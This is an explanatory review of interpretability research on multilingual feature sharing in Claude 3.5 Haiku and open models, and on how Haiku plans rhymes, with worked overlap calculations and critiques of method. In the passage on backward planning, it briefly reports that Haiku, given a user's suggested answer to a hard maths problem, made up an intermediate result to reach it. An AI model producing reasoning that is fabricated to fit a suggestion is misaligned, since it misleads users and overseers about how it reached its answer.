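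English quotation marks also influence the answer indirectly. The feature for an English opening quote has weak and mixed direct effects on the English features for "large", but it suppresses features that would have worked against the English word. Its strongest negative connection is to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and inhibits it in other languages, most strongly in English. If this Romance feature would lower the score of "big" by 0.6 (an invented number), switching it off raises the score by 0.6. English is the default in the sense that the model reaches an English answer mainly by suppressing the alternatives.

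The language swap doesn't fully test this account, because the researchers always replaced the features they removed with another language's. If English is the default, removing the French features without adding any others should push the answer towards "big".

The swaps also leave open how multilingual the shared features are. A model that translated everything into English, found the antonym there and translated it back would pass all three tests too. Lindsey and colleagues think the middle layers are genuinely multilingual, citing features that fire on text in many languages, but a feature for an English concept would also fire on French and Chinese text if the model translated the text into English first. The best evidence is how strongly the shared features promote words in each language, and it places Haiku somewhere between fully multilingual processing and translation through English.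 Researchers also disagree about how much other models work in English.

### Comparing a paragraph with its translation

Lindsey and colleagues also measured sharing over a large set of texts instead of one sentence. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features fired anywhere in each version. For a given layer, let $A$ be the set of features that fire on a paragraph in one language and $B$ the set that fire on its translation. The overlap is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

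$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

It is 0 if the two versions have no active features in common and 1 if they activate exactly the same ones.

In an invented example, an English paragraph about tea activates 600 features in a middle layer, its Chinese translation activates 500, and 220 features fire on both. The union has $600 + 500 - 220 = 880$ features, so $J = 220/880 = 0.25$. An unrelated Chinese paragraph about football also activates 500 features and shares 100 with the English paragraph, so the union is 1,000 and $J = 0.10$. Unrelated texts overlap because some features, such as those for punctuation or the start of a sentence, fire on nearly any text. The researchers used unrelated pairs as their baseline, and only the overlap above it can come from shared meaning.

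The baseline doesn't remove all overlap unrelated to meaning, so some of the overlap between English and French could come from spelling, especially in the early layers. A paragraph about Einstein in 1905 contains the same name and number in both languages, while an unrelated paragraph usually doesn't. English and French also have many similar words, such as "music" and "musique". Comparisons with Chinese have much less of this problem, although numbers may still look the same.

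Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to a language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared, as the antonym circuit would suggest. The first layers have to process the tokens of a particular language and the last layers have to choose one, so only the layers between them have much freedom to work with meanings alone.

Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model in the same comparison. The increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet. This makes the result more convincing, since similar spelling can't account for it.

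Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for general readers, says that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages as a smaller model does. It doesn't specify a layer or a pair of languages, or whether the figure counts only overlap above the baseline, and the ratio depends on these choices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the overlap was 0.125 in the smaller model and 0.25 in Haiku, with a baseline of 0.10 in both. The raw overlap would have doubled, but the overlap above the baseline would have risen sixfold, from 0.025 to 0.15. With 600 and 500 active features as before, the number of shared features would have risen from about 122 to 220, a factor of only 1.8.

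Anthropic also suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. Shared features could plausibly make this possible, but neither the swaps nor the overlap measure tests it. To test it, researchers would have to teach the model a new fact in, say, French and then ask about it in Chinese.

### How much the comparison says about size

Lindsey and colleagues refer only to "the smaller model" in this comparison. It is almost certainly 18L, the 18-layer research model that *Circuit Tracing* uses for most of its examples, since the two papers' acknowledgements list it and Haiku as the models studied. 18L isn't a small copy of Haiku. The table lists the differences that *Circuit Tracing* reports, using the largest transcoder for each model.

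| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Not published | Not published |
| Training of the model | Pretraining only | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | About 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Text used to train the transcoder | About 3 billion tokens of pretraining text | About 16 billion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuning text |

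(Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning then adapts it, for example to hold conversations.)

The transcoders could distort the comparison in either direction, but a simple difference in how often features fire probably doesn't explain the result. Haiku's transcoder has 2.7 times as many active features per token as 18L's, which could by itself make overlap more likely, but it also has three times as many features in total. If nearly all of them are live, the average feature fires about equally rarely in both, once in 114,000 tokens for 18L and once in 128,000 for Haiku.

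Feature splitting probably lowers the overlap measured between languages in Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* found that the "during" features became less general as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder could likewise split one shared feature for smallness into an English feature and a Chinese one, even if the model itself hadn't changed.

Haiku's higher reconstruction error could make the model look more multilingual than it is. A shared feature for tea lowers the transcoder's training loss on text in every language, while a feature for the Chinese word alone lowers it only on Chinese text. A transcoder with too few features to represent everything would tend to keep the shared feature and leave out the Chinese one. Haiku's transcoder leaves nearly twice as large a share of the activity unexplained, so it may be missing more of the features that belong to one language. Nobody has published a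 measurement of either effect. Repeating the comparison with several transcoder sizes for each model could test this, and Anthropic has already trained transcoders from 300,000 features upwards for both.

The two models may have been trained on different mixes of languages, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. *Circuit Tracing* includes French test prompts, such as one about the season after spring, so 18L apparently handles some French. But neither paper reports how much French or Chinese text each model was trained on. If 18L saw much less Chinese, it would have been less likely to develop features shared with Chinese, whatever its size. That would also explain why Haiku's advantage was largest for pairs that include Chinese, which otherwise looks like the best evidence that the larger model is more abstract. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer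 Transcoders* (2025) compares models retrained with different proportions of English and other languages, and reports that the proportions shape the internal representations.

Fine-tuning is another possible cause, since 18L was not fine-tuned. Lindsey and colleagues found that fine-tuning created new general features in Haiku, such as one for harmful requests that combines many specific kinds of harm. They didn't test whether it also leads languages to share more features.

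Comparing only two models can't separate these causes from size. Lindsey and colleagues write that shared features make up a larger fraction of a model's representations as the model gets bigger. In their discussion section, they say more cautiously that the comparison with "a smaller, less capable model" suggests a link between general representations and capability. Even this claim rests on one comparison, which can't show whether sharing rises steadily with size, levels off or depends mostly on the training text.

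The comparison between 18L and Haiku also comes from a single laboratory, and outsiders can't rerun it because they don't have access to either model's parameters. The circuit-tracing method no longer depends on Anthropic alone, because researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Decode and Anthropic have published replications and extensions of it on Neuronpedia.

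## Shared language features in open models

Researchers have found features shared across languages in open models with 8 billion, 1 billion and 178 million parameters, so a model doesn't have to be large to have them. It is harder to tell whether sharing increases with model size, because the studies measure sharing differently and open models differ in their training languages as well as their size.

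### Grammar in Llama 3 and Aya

English usually marks a plural with an "s", while Turkish adds "-lar" or "-ler", so a feature that responds to plurals in both languages has to track grammar rather than spelling. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in the middle layer of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya 23. More than 90 per cent of Llama 3's training text was English, whereas Aya 23's developers built it to support 23 languages.

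The researchers trained a separate probe for each grammatical concept in each of those 23 languages, for example one for gender in Spanish. They then needed to know which dictionary features each probe's answer depended on. Activation patching would take a separate run for every feature, so they used a faster estimate of the effect of changing a feature's activity $a$ on the probe's score $m$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\left(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\right).$$

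Here $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the feature's actual activity and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the value that would replace it. If the slope is 0.5 and the activity would drop from 4 to 0, the estimated effect is −2. (In practice they used a more accurate and more expensive version of this formula.)

They kept the 32 most influential features for each probe and compared the lists between languages. The overlap, again measured as intersection over union, reached 50 per cent for some concepts, which means about 21 of the 32 features were shared. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. With a few exceptions, the amount of overlap between languages was similar in Llama and Aya, despite their very different training languages.

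The probes depended heavily on the shared features. When the researchers removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages, the average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61 per cent, which is close to guessing. Removing only the quarter of those features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64 per cent.

The overlap may be somewhat inflated, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained their dictionaries mostly on English text. Such a dictionary is unlikely to learn a feature for something that occurs only in Turkish, so the features that represent Turkish text are mostly ones that also represent English. The researchers checked that the dictionaries reconstructed other languages well, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

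They also tested shared features by steering the model, which doesn't depend on counting overlap. They had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish, and set one shared feature to a multiple of its normal maximum while it wrote. If the feature stood for the past tense, a present-tense sentence should come out in the past. This often worked and rarely changed any other grammatical concept, though for some concepts one feature wasn't enough. They also had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a probe barely affected what the model wrote, so the overlap figures probably include features that matter more for reading a language than for writing it.

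### Frequent features in a 1-billion-parameter model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) counted shared and language-specific features in all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They ran text in 15 languages through the model and used a public dictionary of 131,072 features for the output of each layer's feed-forward block, or about 2.1 million features in total.

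They counted a feature only if, in at least one language, it fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of the text examples. They then assigned it to every language in which it fired at least half as often as in the language where it fired most. A feature that fires on 40 per cent of French tokens, 25 per cent of Spanish tokens and 5 per cent of Thai tokens would belong to French and Spanish. Of the features they counted, 540 belonged to a single language and 503 to two or more.

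Features specific to one language and features shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. This only partly matches Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the first layers were highly specific to one language.

The frequency rule may explain the difference. Each dictionary allows 32 active features per token, so the average feature fires on one token in 4,096. A feature that fires on one token in ten fires about 400 times as often. It might respond to common function words or sentence structure, but it can't represent an idea like smallness, which hardly any text mentions that often. The 1,043 features that passed are about one in 2,000 of the total, and the study does not establish how many of the others respond to the same idea in several languages.

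Still, the count shows that a 1B model has features common to many languages. The model also uses them. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features common to all 15 languages, the model predicted text less well in every language. Suppressing the features specific to one language mostly worsened prediction in that language, though the effect was weaker for English.

### Five models with very different amounts of sharing

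*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) compared models from four families using one procedure. Each model attempted up to 250 school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out its reasoning. The researchers kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, and recorded the model's activity as it processed its written reasoning a second time.

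They trained a dictionary for each layer that allows exactly $K = 128$ active features per token. To compare two languages, they matched positions by counting backwards from the end of the reasoning, and counted the features that were active at both positions. If $S$ is that set, the shared fraction is

$$\phi = \frac{|S|}{K}.$$

So 64 features in common would give a shared fraction of 50 per cent.

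| Model | Parameters | Layers tested | Problems solved in all six languages | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7B | 16 to 26 | 151 | 11–62%, rising with depth |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 11 to 27 | 60 | 4–6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.8B | 1 to 20 | 63 | 1–17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 15 to 30 | 137 | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4B | 21 to 34 | 202 | 13–51%, rising with depth |

Most of Gemma's 90 per cent overlap has little to do with the problem being solved, so it is weaker evidence of language-independent reasoning than it looks. Gemma activates about the same features on different problems too, and many of them may respond to step-by-step maths text in general. Lindsey and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in Claude with pairs of unrelated paragraphs, but the shared fraction is not corrected for it.

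A model can also activate the same feature in two languages but use it differently in each. To test this, Bogdanov and Huang took the features active in both languages, replaced their values in one language with the values from the other, and checked whether the model's most likely next token changed. It changed in 18 to 63 per cent of cases in Gemma, depending on the layer, and in 9 to 18 per cent in Llama. Gemma's output would be expected to change more often, because each swap replaces about 115 values, compared with about 7 in Llama. But if the shared features were fully interchangeable, even the larger swap should have changed little.

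The researchers also trained a second kind of dictionary, which rewards similar feature activity whenever the model works on the same problem. It made the languages look more alike at nearly every layer of every model. It also reduced the disruption per swapped feature at all 25 layers in the two Qwen models, but increased it at all 16 layers in Gemma. Training a dictionary to reward similarity can therefore increase the measured similarity between languages without finding features that are interchangeable in the model.

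These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's overlap figure, partly because the denominators differ. Anthropic divides by all the features active in either text. With 128 active features on each side, the union has $2K - |S|$ members, so the same data would give

$$J = \frac{|S|}{2K - |S|} = \frac{\phi}{2 - \phi}.$$

A shared fraction of 90 per cent becomes an overlap of 82 per cent, and 62 per cent becomes 45.

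Larger differences remain after that conversion. Anthropic counted a feature as shared if it fired anywhere in a paragraph and anywhere in its translation. Bogdanov and Huang compared single positions, and a position 50 tokens from the end may belong to a different step of the argument in German than in Chinese. A feature that fires a few tokens earlier in one language counts as unshared, which could account for part of Llama's low score. Bogdanov and Huang also learned their dictionaries from maths reasoning alone, and the dictionaries have only 8,192 to 12,288 features, while Haiku's transcoder has roughly 3,000 times as many. A dictionary that small has much less room for separate features in each language. Llama's 5 per cent doesn't contradict the 50 per cent that Brinkmann and colleagues found in a larger Llama model, because the 50 per cent covers only the features that mattered most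 for a grammatical concept.

The five models can still be compared with each other. Four of them have between 3 and 4 billion parameters, yet their shared fractions range from about 5 per cent in Llama to about 90 per cent in Gemma. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale. Their data support the claim about scale better than the claim about architecture, because the model families also differ in training text, in how they split words into tokens, and in much else.

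### Do models work in English?

If shared features exist, they could still be English features that other languages borrow. Wendler and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for this by reading the middle layers of Llama 2 with the logit lens. This tool takes the residual stream $h$ at an intermediate layer and treats it as if it came from the last one:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U h),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix of vocabulary vectors. When Llama 2 worked on a prompt without any English in it, the lens tended to find the English word for the answer before the word in the target language. Schut and colleagues (2025) also reported a bias towards English-like representations whatever the input language, according to the summary in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*.

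Brinkmann and colleagues argue that the common language inside a model may consist of concepts, biased towards how English expresses them. They cite Dumas and colleagues, who used patching to move a concept such as "car" between prompts in different languages without changing the output language. If the model stored only the English word, the concept and the language would be harder to separate.

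The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because the logit lens can only show words. French and Chinese prompts also activate Haiku's shared features for "large", but these features often favour the English words, so the lens would show English. An English word in the lens is therefore compatible with both views.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the answer depends on the tool. They applied three tools to the same activity in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first was the plain logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that its activity resembles the last layer's. The third fits a cluster to the model's activity on each language and finds which cluster a given activity vector most likely belongs to, without decoding the activity into words.

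On open-ended prompts, the plain lens showed much more English than the other two. The clusters mostly indicated the language of the prompt, even in the layers between half and three-quarters of the way through the model, where the plain lens still showed a lot of English. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

Each of these tools can bias the result. The tuned lens learns to predict the final layer's output, so it may hide a real English stage. The clusters come from the model's activity on text in each language, so they may tend to reflect the input language. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which tool is most accurate, and they did not change the model's activity to test which tool's reading predicts its behaviour.

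The plain lens, which finds the most English of any of the tools, consistently found less of it in the more multilingual models. In translations between two languages other than English, Llama 2 7B kept a high probability on English words through many layers. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 8B and weaker still in Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of the three. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* also concludes from earlier work that a model's inner language follows its training data. One of its examples is a model that, after developers adapted it to a new language, still formed its predictions in the old one until the last layers.

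Newer models can lean towards English too. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, applied the logit lens at the first token of the models' reasoning and found that Qwen-3 shifted to English in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. The study describes this evidence as suggestive, not causal. The result may also reflect that Qwen-3 was about to reason in English.

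### Model size or training languages

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) proposes that training data determines the inner language. This is hard to test on released models because they differ in many other ways. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tested it by training new ones. These had 12 layers and 178 million parameters, and were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20 to 90 per cent of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally. One further model was trained without English.

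They scored each transcoder feature by how evenly it fires across the five languages. If $p_l$ is the share of a feature's active text samples that are in language $l$, the score is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l,$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that fires in only one language scores 0, one that fires equally in two scores $\log 2 / \log 5 \approx 0.43$, and one that fires equally in all five scores 1.

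In every mixture, the scores were low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. This held even when English made up 90 per cent of the text and each other language only 2.5 per cent. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6, so sharing features in the middle layers doesn't require English. However, as the English share increased, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77 to 84 per cent.

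The study also tested a second set of models, with 4 layers and 68 million parameters, and their scores were similar at every layer. The researchers suggest that scores rise and fall across layers only in models above a minimum size. But they trained the smaller models on simple children's stories and the larger ones on web text, so the difference could come from the training text. A four-layer model also has few middle layers where scores could peak.

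Comparing models within one released family avoids some of these problems, but the results are mixed. In the Qwen3 models that Bogdanov and Huang tested, the shared fraction at the last layer they examined was 62 per cent for the 1.7B model and 51 per cent for the 4B model. *Qwen-Scope* compared the 1.7B and 8B models on a narrower question, whether the features most associated with toxic text are the same in different languages. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers of both models. It was somewhat stronger and more stable in the 8B model, but that model's dictionary was also larger, and toxicity is only one concept. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found similar partial sharing in Gemma 2 9B. A toxicity classifier trained on the model's features for English text also worked in Chinese, French, Spanish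 and Russian, but less well than classifiers trained on each language.

The amount of sharing also changes as a model of fixed size trains. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) followed models through training and measured how consistently they ranked answers to the same factual questions in two languages. For languages with the same script, this consistency reached 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion tokens and then barely changed. For languages with different scripts, it rose by only 0.04 to 0.07. The similarity of the models' internal representations kept developing throughout training. If a larger model is also trained on more text, some of its extra similarity may come from the text rather than its size.

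Bayazit and colleagues saw changes of this kind in two models with public training snapshots. In Apertus 8B, both the clusters and the lens results changed sharply between about 20 and 40 per cent of the way through training, mostly in the late layers. In OLMo-2 7B, the clusters already separated the languages in the earliest snapshot, while the lens results took another 20 to 30 per cent of training to stabilise.

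How a model splits words into tokens also matters. *Alignment without Transfer* reports that a tokenizer designed to treat languages more equally made answers readable up to two layers earlier. In the retrained five-language models, the tokenizer often broke Arabic words into small fragments, so the first layers had to reassemble the words before processing their meaning.

These results make language mix a better explanation than model size for how strongly a model's shared representations lean towards English. Neither explains how much sharing occurs. Llama 3 and Aya share grammar features about equally despite very different training text, and models of nearly the same size can differ by 85 points. Shared features formed even in the models trained on very little Chinese, which weakens one objection to Anthropic's comparison, that 18L may simply have been trained on less Chinese than Haiku.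 But the results give little support to Anthropic's explanation, because the comparisons within the Qwen3 family point in different directions and stop at 8 billion parameters.

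## How Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

The language circuits described so far all determine the very next word. A rhyming couplet is harder for a model that writes one token at a time, because the second line has to make sense and also end on the right sound several words later. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways Claude 3.5 Haiku could do this. It could improvise, writing the line without regard for the rhyme until it reaches the end, then choosing a word that fits and rhymes. Or it could plan, choosing the last word before it starts the line and then writing a line that leads up to it.

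According to Anthropic's summary, the team set out to show that the model didn't plan its rhymes, but found that it did.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen later based a formal definition of planning on the Claude work. In what they call forward planning, a representation inside the model causes it to produce a particular word more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit.

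One example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning only, because the representation probably doesn't cause the model to write "is", which is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

To put this in symbols, let $z$ be the activity of the features for a planned word $t$ at position $n$, and let $\text{do}(z=0)$ mean that researchers switch those features off and let the model run on. Forward planning requires that

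$$P\left(x_{n+k}=t \mid \text{do}(z=0)\right) < P\left(x_{n+k}=t\right), \qquad k>1,$$

where $x_{n+k}$ is the token that the model writes $k$ positions later. Backward planning requires a similar drop for some word $c$ that prepares the way for $t$:

$$P\left(x_{n+j}=c \mid \text{do}(z=0)\right) < P\left(x_{n+j}=c\right), \qquad 0<j<k.$$

Planning backwards can mean looking just one word ahead. In a discussion of the work, an Anthropic researcher gave the example of asking Claude what someone who studies the stars is called. To answer "An astronomer", the model has to choose "An" over "A" based on the word that comes next. So even training a model only to predict the next word rewards some looking ahead. The researcher said that Claude does work backwards from "astronomer", but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

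### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When they took the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers then built a feature circuit for "rabbit" by tracing back from that word. An important group of features was active on the line break, the token between the two lines, before Haiku had written any of the second line. If Haiku had improvised, the important features should have been at the end of the second line, with one path for the rhyme and another for the sense.

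The circuit starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activate rhyme features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". The rhyme features activate features for particular words with that ending, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, these word features strengthen features that promote "rabbit", which raise that word's score. The full circuit also has features that promote words containing the "ab" sound of "grab", so the match extends beyond the final syllable.

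The candidate features appear to be the model's ordinary features for "rabbit" and "habit", which makes their activity hard to interpret by itself. The rabbit feature, for example, also fires when the model reads about rabbits, and since the first line mentions a carrot, it could be active just because of the topic. The "habit" feature is better evidence that the features at the line break are there for the rhyme, because habits have nothing to do with carrots.

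Finding the plan on a line break is less surprising. Lindsey and colleagues often saw models store important information on punctuation, and they cite earlier work that found sentiment stored on commas and the dates of news headlines on full stops.

### Changing the last word

To test whether Haiku uses these features, Lindsey and colleagues changed them at the line break and measured how the line would end. They kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" fixed. The table gives the most likely endings.

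| Change at the line break | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

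With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku almost always switched to its other candidate, "habit", even though "a starving habit" makes little sense. With both suppressed, no ending had more than a 7 per cent chance, which suggests that Haiku had no third candidate ready. Some of these endings, such as "crab, it" and "bandit", still rhyme, so Haiku may have some ability to improvise when it loses its planned words.

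The rhyme could also change while the line still made sense. With the "it" rhyme removed, Haiku ended the line with jaguars and cobras, which fit the idea of starving but don't rhyme with "grab it". With an "ee" rhyme added, it ended the line with animals whose names end in that sound.

"Green" fits badly after "a starving", and Haiku sometimes added a noun before it, as in "gremlin green". The three endings with "green" total 41 per cent. When the researchers tried the same change at each token, it had an effect only at the line break. If the change simply made "green" more likely wherever they applied it, it should also have worked on the words closer to the end.

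The researchers changed the features even more than in the antonym experiment, by multiples of 10 to 15 instead of 6, so these results are also weak evidence of what the features do at normal strength.

### Changing the words before it

The experiments on the last word can't show backward planning, because the researchers fixed every word before it. A model could store "rabbit" at the line break, choose the next six words without using it, and retrieve it at the end, though the line would then make sense only by luck.

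To test for this, the researchers built a second circuit, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features were active in it, and they promoted a group of features that usually fire before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed its wording to suit "habit" instead. The paper's example of a line ending in "habit" is "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison.

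This meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition, since the plan for "rabbit" causes wording that makes "rabbit" fit. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the same couplet as its motivating example but defines planning more strictly, requiring the planned word to influence all the words leading up to it. The published tests on the couplet don't show this. Both versions of the line begin with "His hunger was", so the choice between "rabbit" and "habit" seems to matter only from the fourth word on.

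Lindsey and colleagues also report Haiku working backwards on a hard maths problem. When a user suggested an answer, the model made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. The goal there came from the prompt, whereas Haiku came up with its own goal in the couplet.

### Planned words in 25 other poems

The researchers also changed Haiku's planned word and let it rewrite the whole second line, estimating the probability of each ending from 500 samples per experiment. Haiku changed the structure of the line so that it could end with the new word.

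To test whether they could change the planned word in more than one couplet, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line on the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. If every poem received both words, that would be 35 out of 50, with a 95 per cent interval of about 57 to 83 per cent. Chance can't explain the result, because few of these poems would otherwise have ended on either word, and the injected word usually didn't rhyme.

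The successful lines differ in how well they prepare for the ending. After a first line about moonlight, Haiku's original second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads up to the new word from the start. With "rabbit" injected, it kept "Illuminating" and put the animal at the end. In a poem about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where the last word doesn't seem to fit. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends on "hare", so the 70 per cent success rate may include words close in meaning to the injected one.

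*What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a way to measure this difference. After steering a model towards a rhyme, researchers have it write the last word of the line again and count how often it returns to the planned word. If the earlier words lead up to "green", the model should choose it more often than it does after lines it wrote while steered towards a different rhyme. "Upon the meadow's verdant" would probably do well on this test and "who tried to be helpful and" would probably fail, but Lindsey and colleagues count both as successes in their 70 per cent figure.

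The injections also don't measure how often Haiku plans without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their transcoder had no features for the other planned words, or Haiku doesn't always plan. Activation patching between poems with different rhymes could help distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't rely on learned features. Ma and Rui call a position a causally active planning site only if such a patch substantially redirects the output towards the other rhyme.

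Anthropic's general claim is that Claude plans "many words ahead". In the carrot couplet, Claude plans the seventh word of the line, and the plan is one word or a choice between two. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that more complex plans could work this way, with a fixed set of features that each represent one possible goal.

### What the circuits leave out

The most important thing this circuit leaves out is probably how attention works, which also left one link missing from the antonym circuit. The model represents the plan at the line break but uses it several tokens later, and the circuit doesn't explain why the attention heads at the end of the line read from the line break.

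*Circuit Tracing* has a simpler example of the same gap. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The circuit shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not how the model found it. Four months after the two papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, introduced a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and includes these interactions in the circuits.

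The error terms are a second gap because they feed into other parts of a circuit but have no inputs, so nobody can trace where their contribution came from. For one request in scrambled spelling, error terms made up nearly all of the circuit at the scrambled words, and the researchers couldn't find out what had led Haiku to refuse. The couplet's circuit was clearer, but part of the plan could still be in the error terms.

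A circuit also includes only active features. "Bandit" became a possible ending after the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", but the original circuit can't show whether Haiku had features for such words that the context was inhibiting.

With the default settings, pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of a graph's nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Researchers then simplify what remains by labelling and grouping the features. Lindsey and colleagues did this before they measured the effects of changing the features, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. But they usually changed several features at once, and they tried a range of layers and kept the layer with the largest effect. Both choices made the experiments more likely to succeed.

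Even a complete circuit would describe how the transcoder computes the answer, and Haiku may compute it differently. *Circuit Tracing* compared how the two respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, their responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. This is another reason to trust the changes in what Haiku wrote more than the circuit diagram.

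The method is also slow. Anthropic estimated that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words, which helps explain why the detailed evidence comes from one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs. Outsiders can browse the published circuits, but they can't trace Haiku's circuits for other poems or change its features.

Researchers can study open models, though often with a different kind of transcoder. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models often pick a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead. They used transcoders that each cover one layer, while the Haiku study used cross-layer transcoders. Single-layer transcoders produce long chains of similar features, which cross-layer transcoders avoid, and one missing feature can break a chain. In *Circuit Tracing*, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with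 single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. A plan may therefore be easier to find in Haiku's circuits than in Qwen3's, even if both models have one.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model when studying languages, but not when studying poetry. Their open questions include how planning emerges with scale and whether it appears abruptly.

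## Planning in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They had no transcoders for the 32B model, so they used it only in tests that don't need them. Every transcoder has 163,840 features regardless of model size, so a trend across the models can't come from a difference in the number of features.

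They began with tasks much easier than poetry, which only require the model to plan one word past the next one. One is choosing between "a" and "an" before the name of a profession. An Anthropic researcher had described this example for Claude but had not published an experiment on it.

### Why a successful probe doesn't show planning

Most earlier claims of planning in open models relied on probes. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activity at the end of a prompt, before it wrote anything, and trained probes to predict properties of the coming reply, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps and the animal that would appear in a story. The probes clearly beat guessing, and within each of four model families the larger models scored higher. Dong and colleagues describe this predictability as planning.

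Hanna and Ameisen don't, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. They repeated the animal experiment to see whether that had happened. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals, usually 600 or more, and trained a probe to name the animal from the activity at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the original study, the probe's F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25.)

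They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal and, at every layer, replaced the activity at the first prompt's last token with the activity from the second. If the probe had found a plan, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and the animal usually didn't change.

The probe may have predicted the animal from the story's setting. A story that starts at a pond is more likely to feature a frog than a fox, and a probe can learn this even if the model hasn't chosen an animal yet. The patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the model could still use the setting there when it wrote the animal. A plan spread over several positions would also survive the patch, so the experiment doesn't rule one out. But the words before the animal don't suggest preparation either. One model wrote about "a small,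 curious fox", and those adjectives fit many animals.

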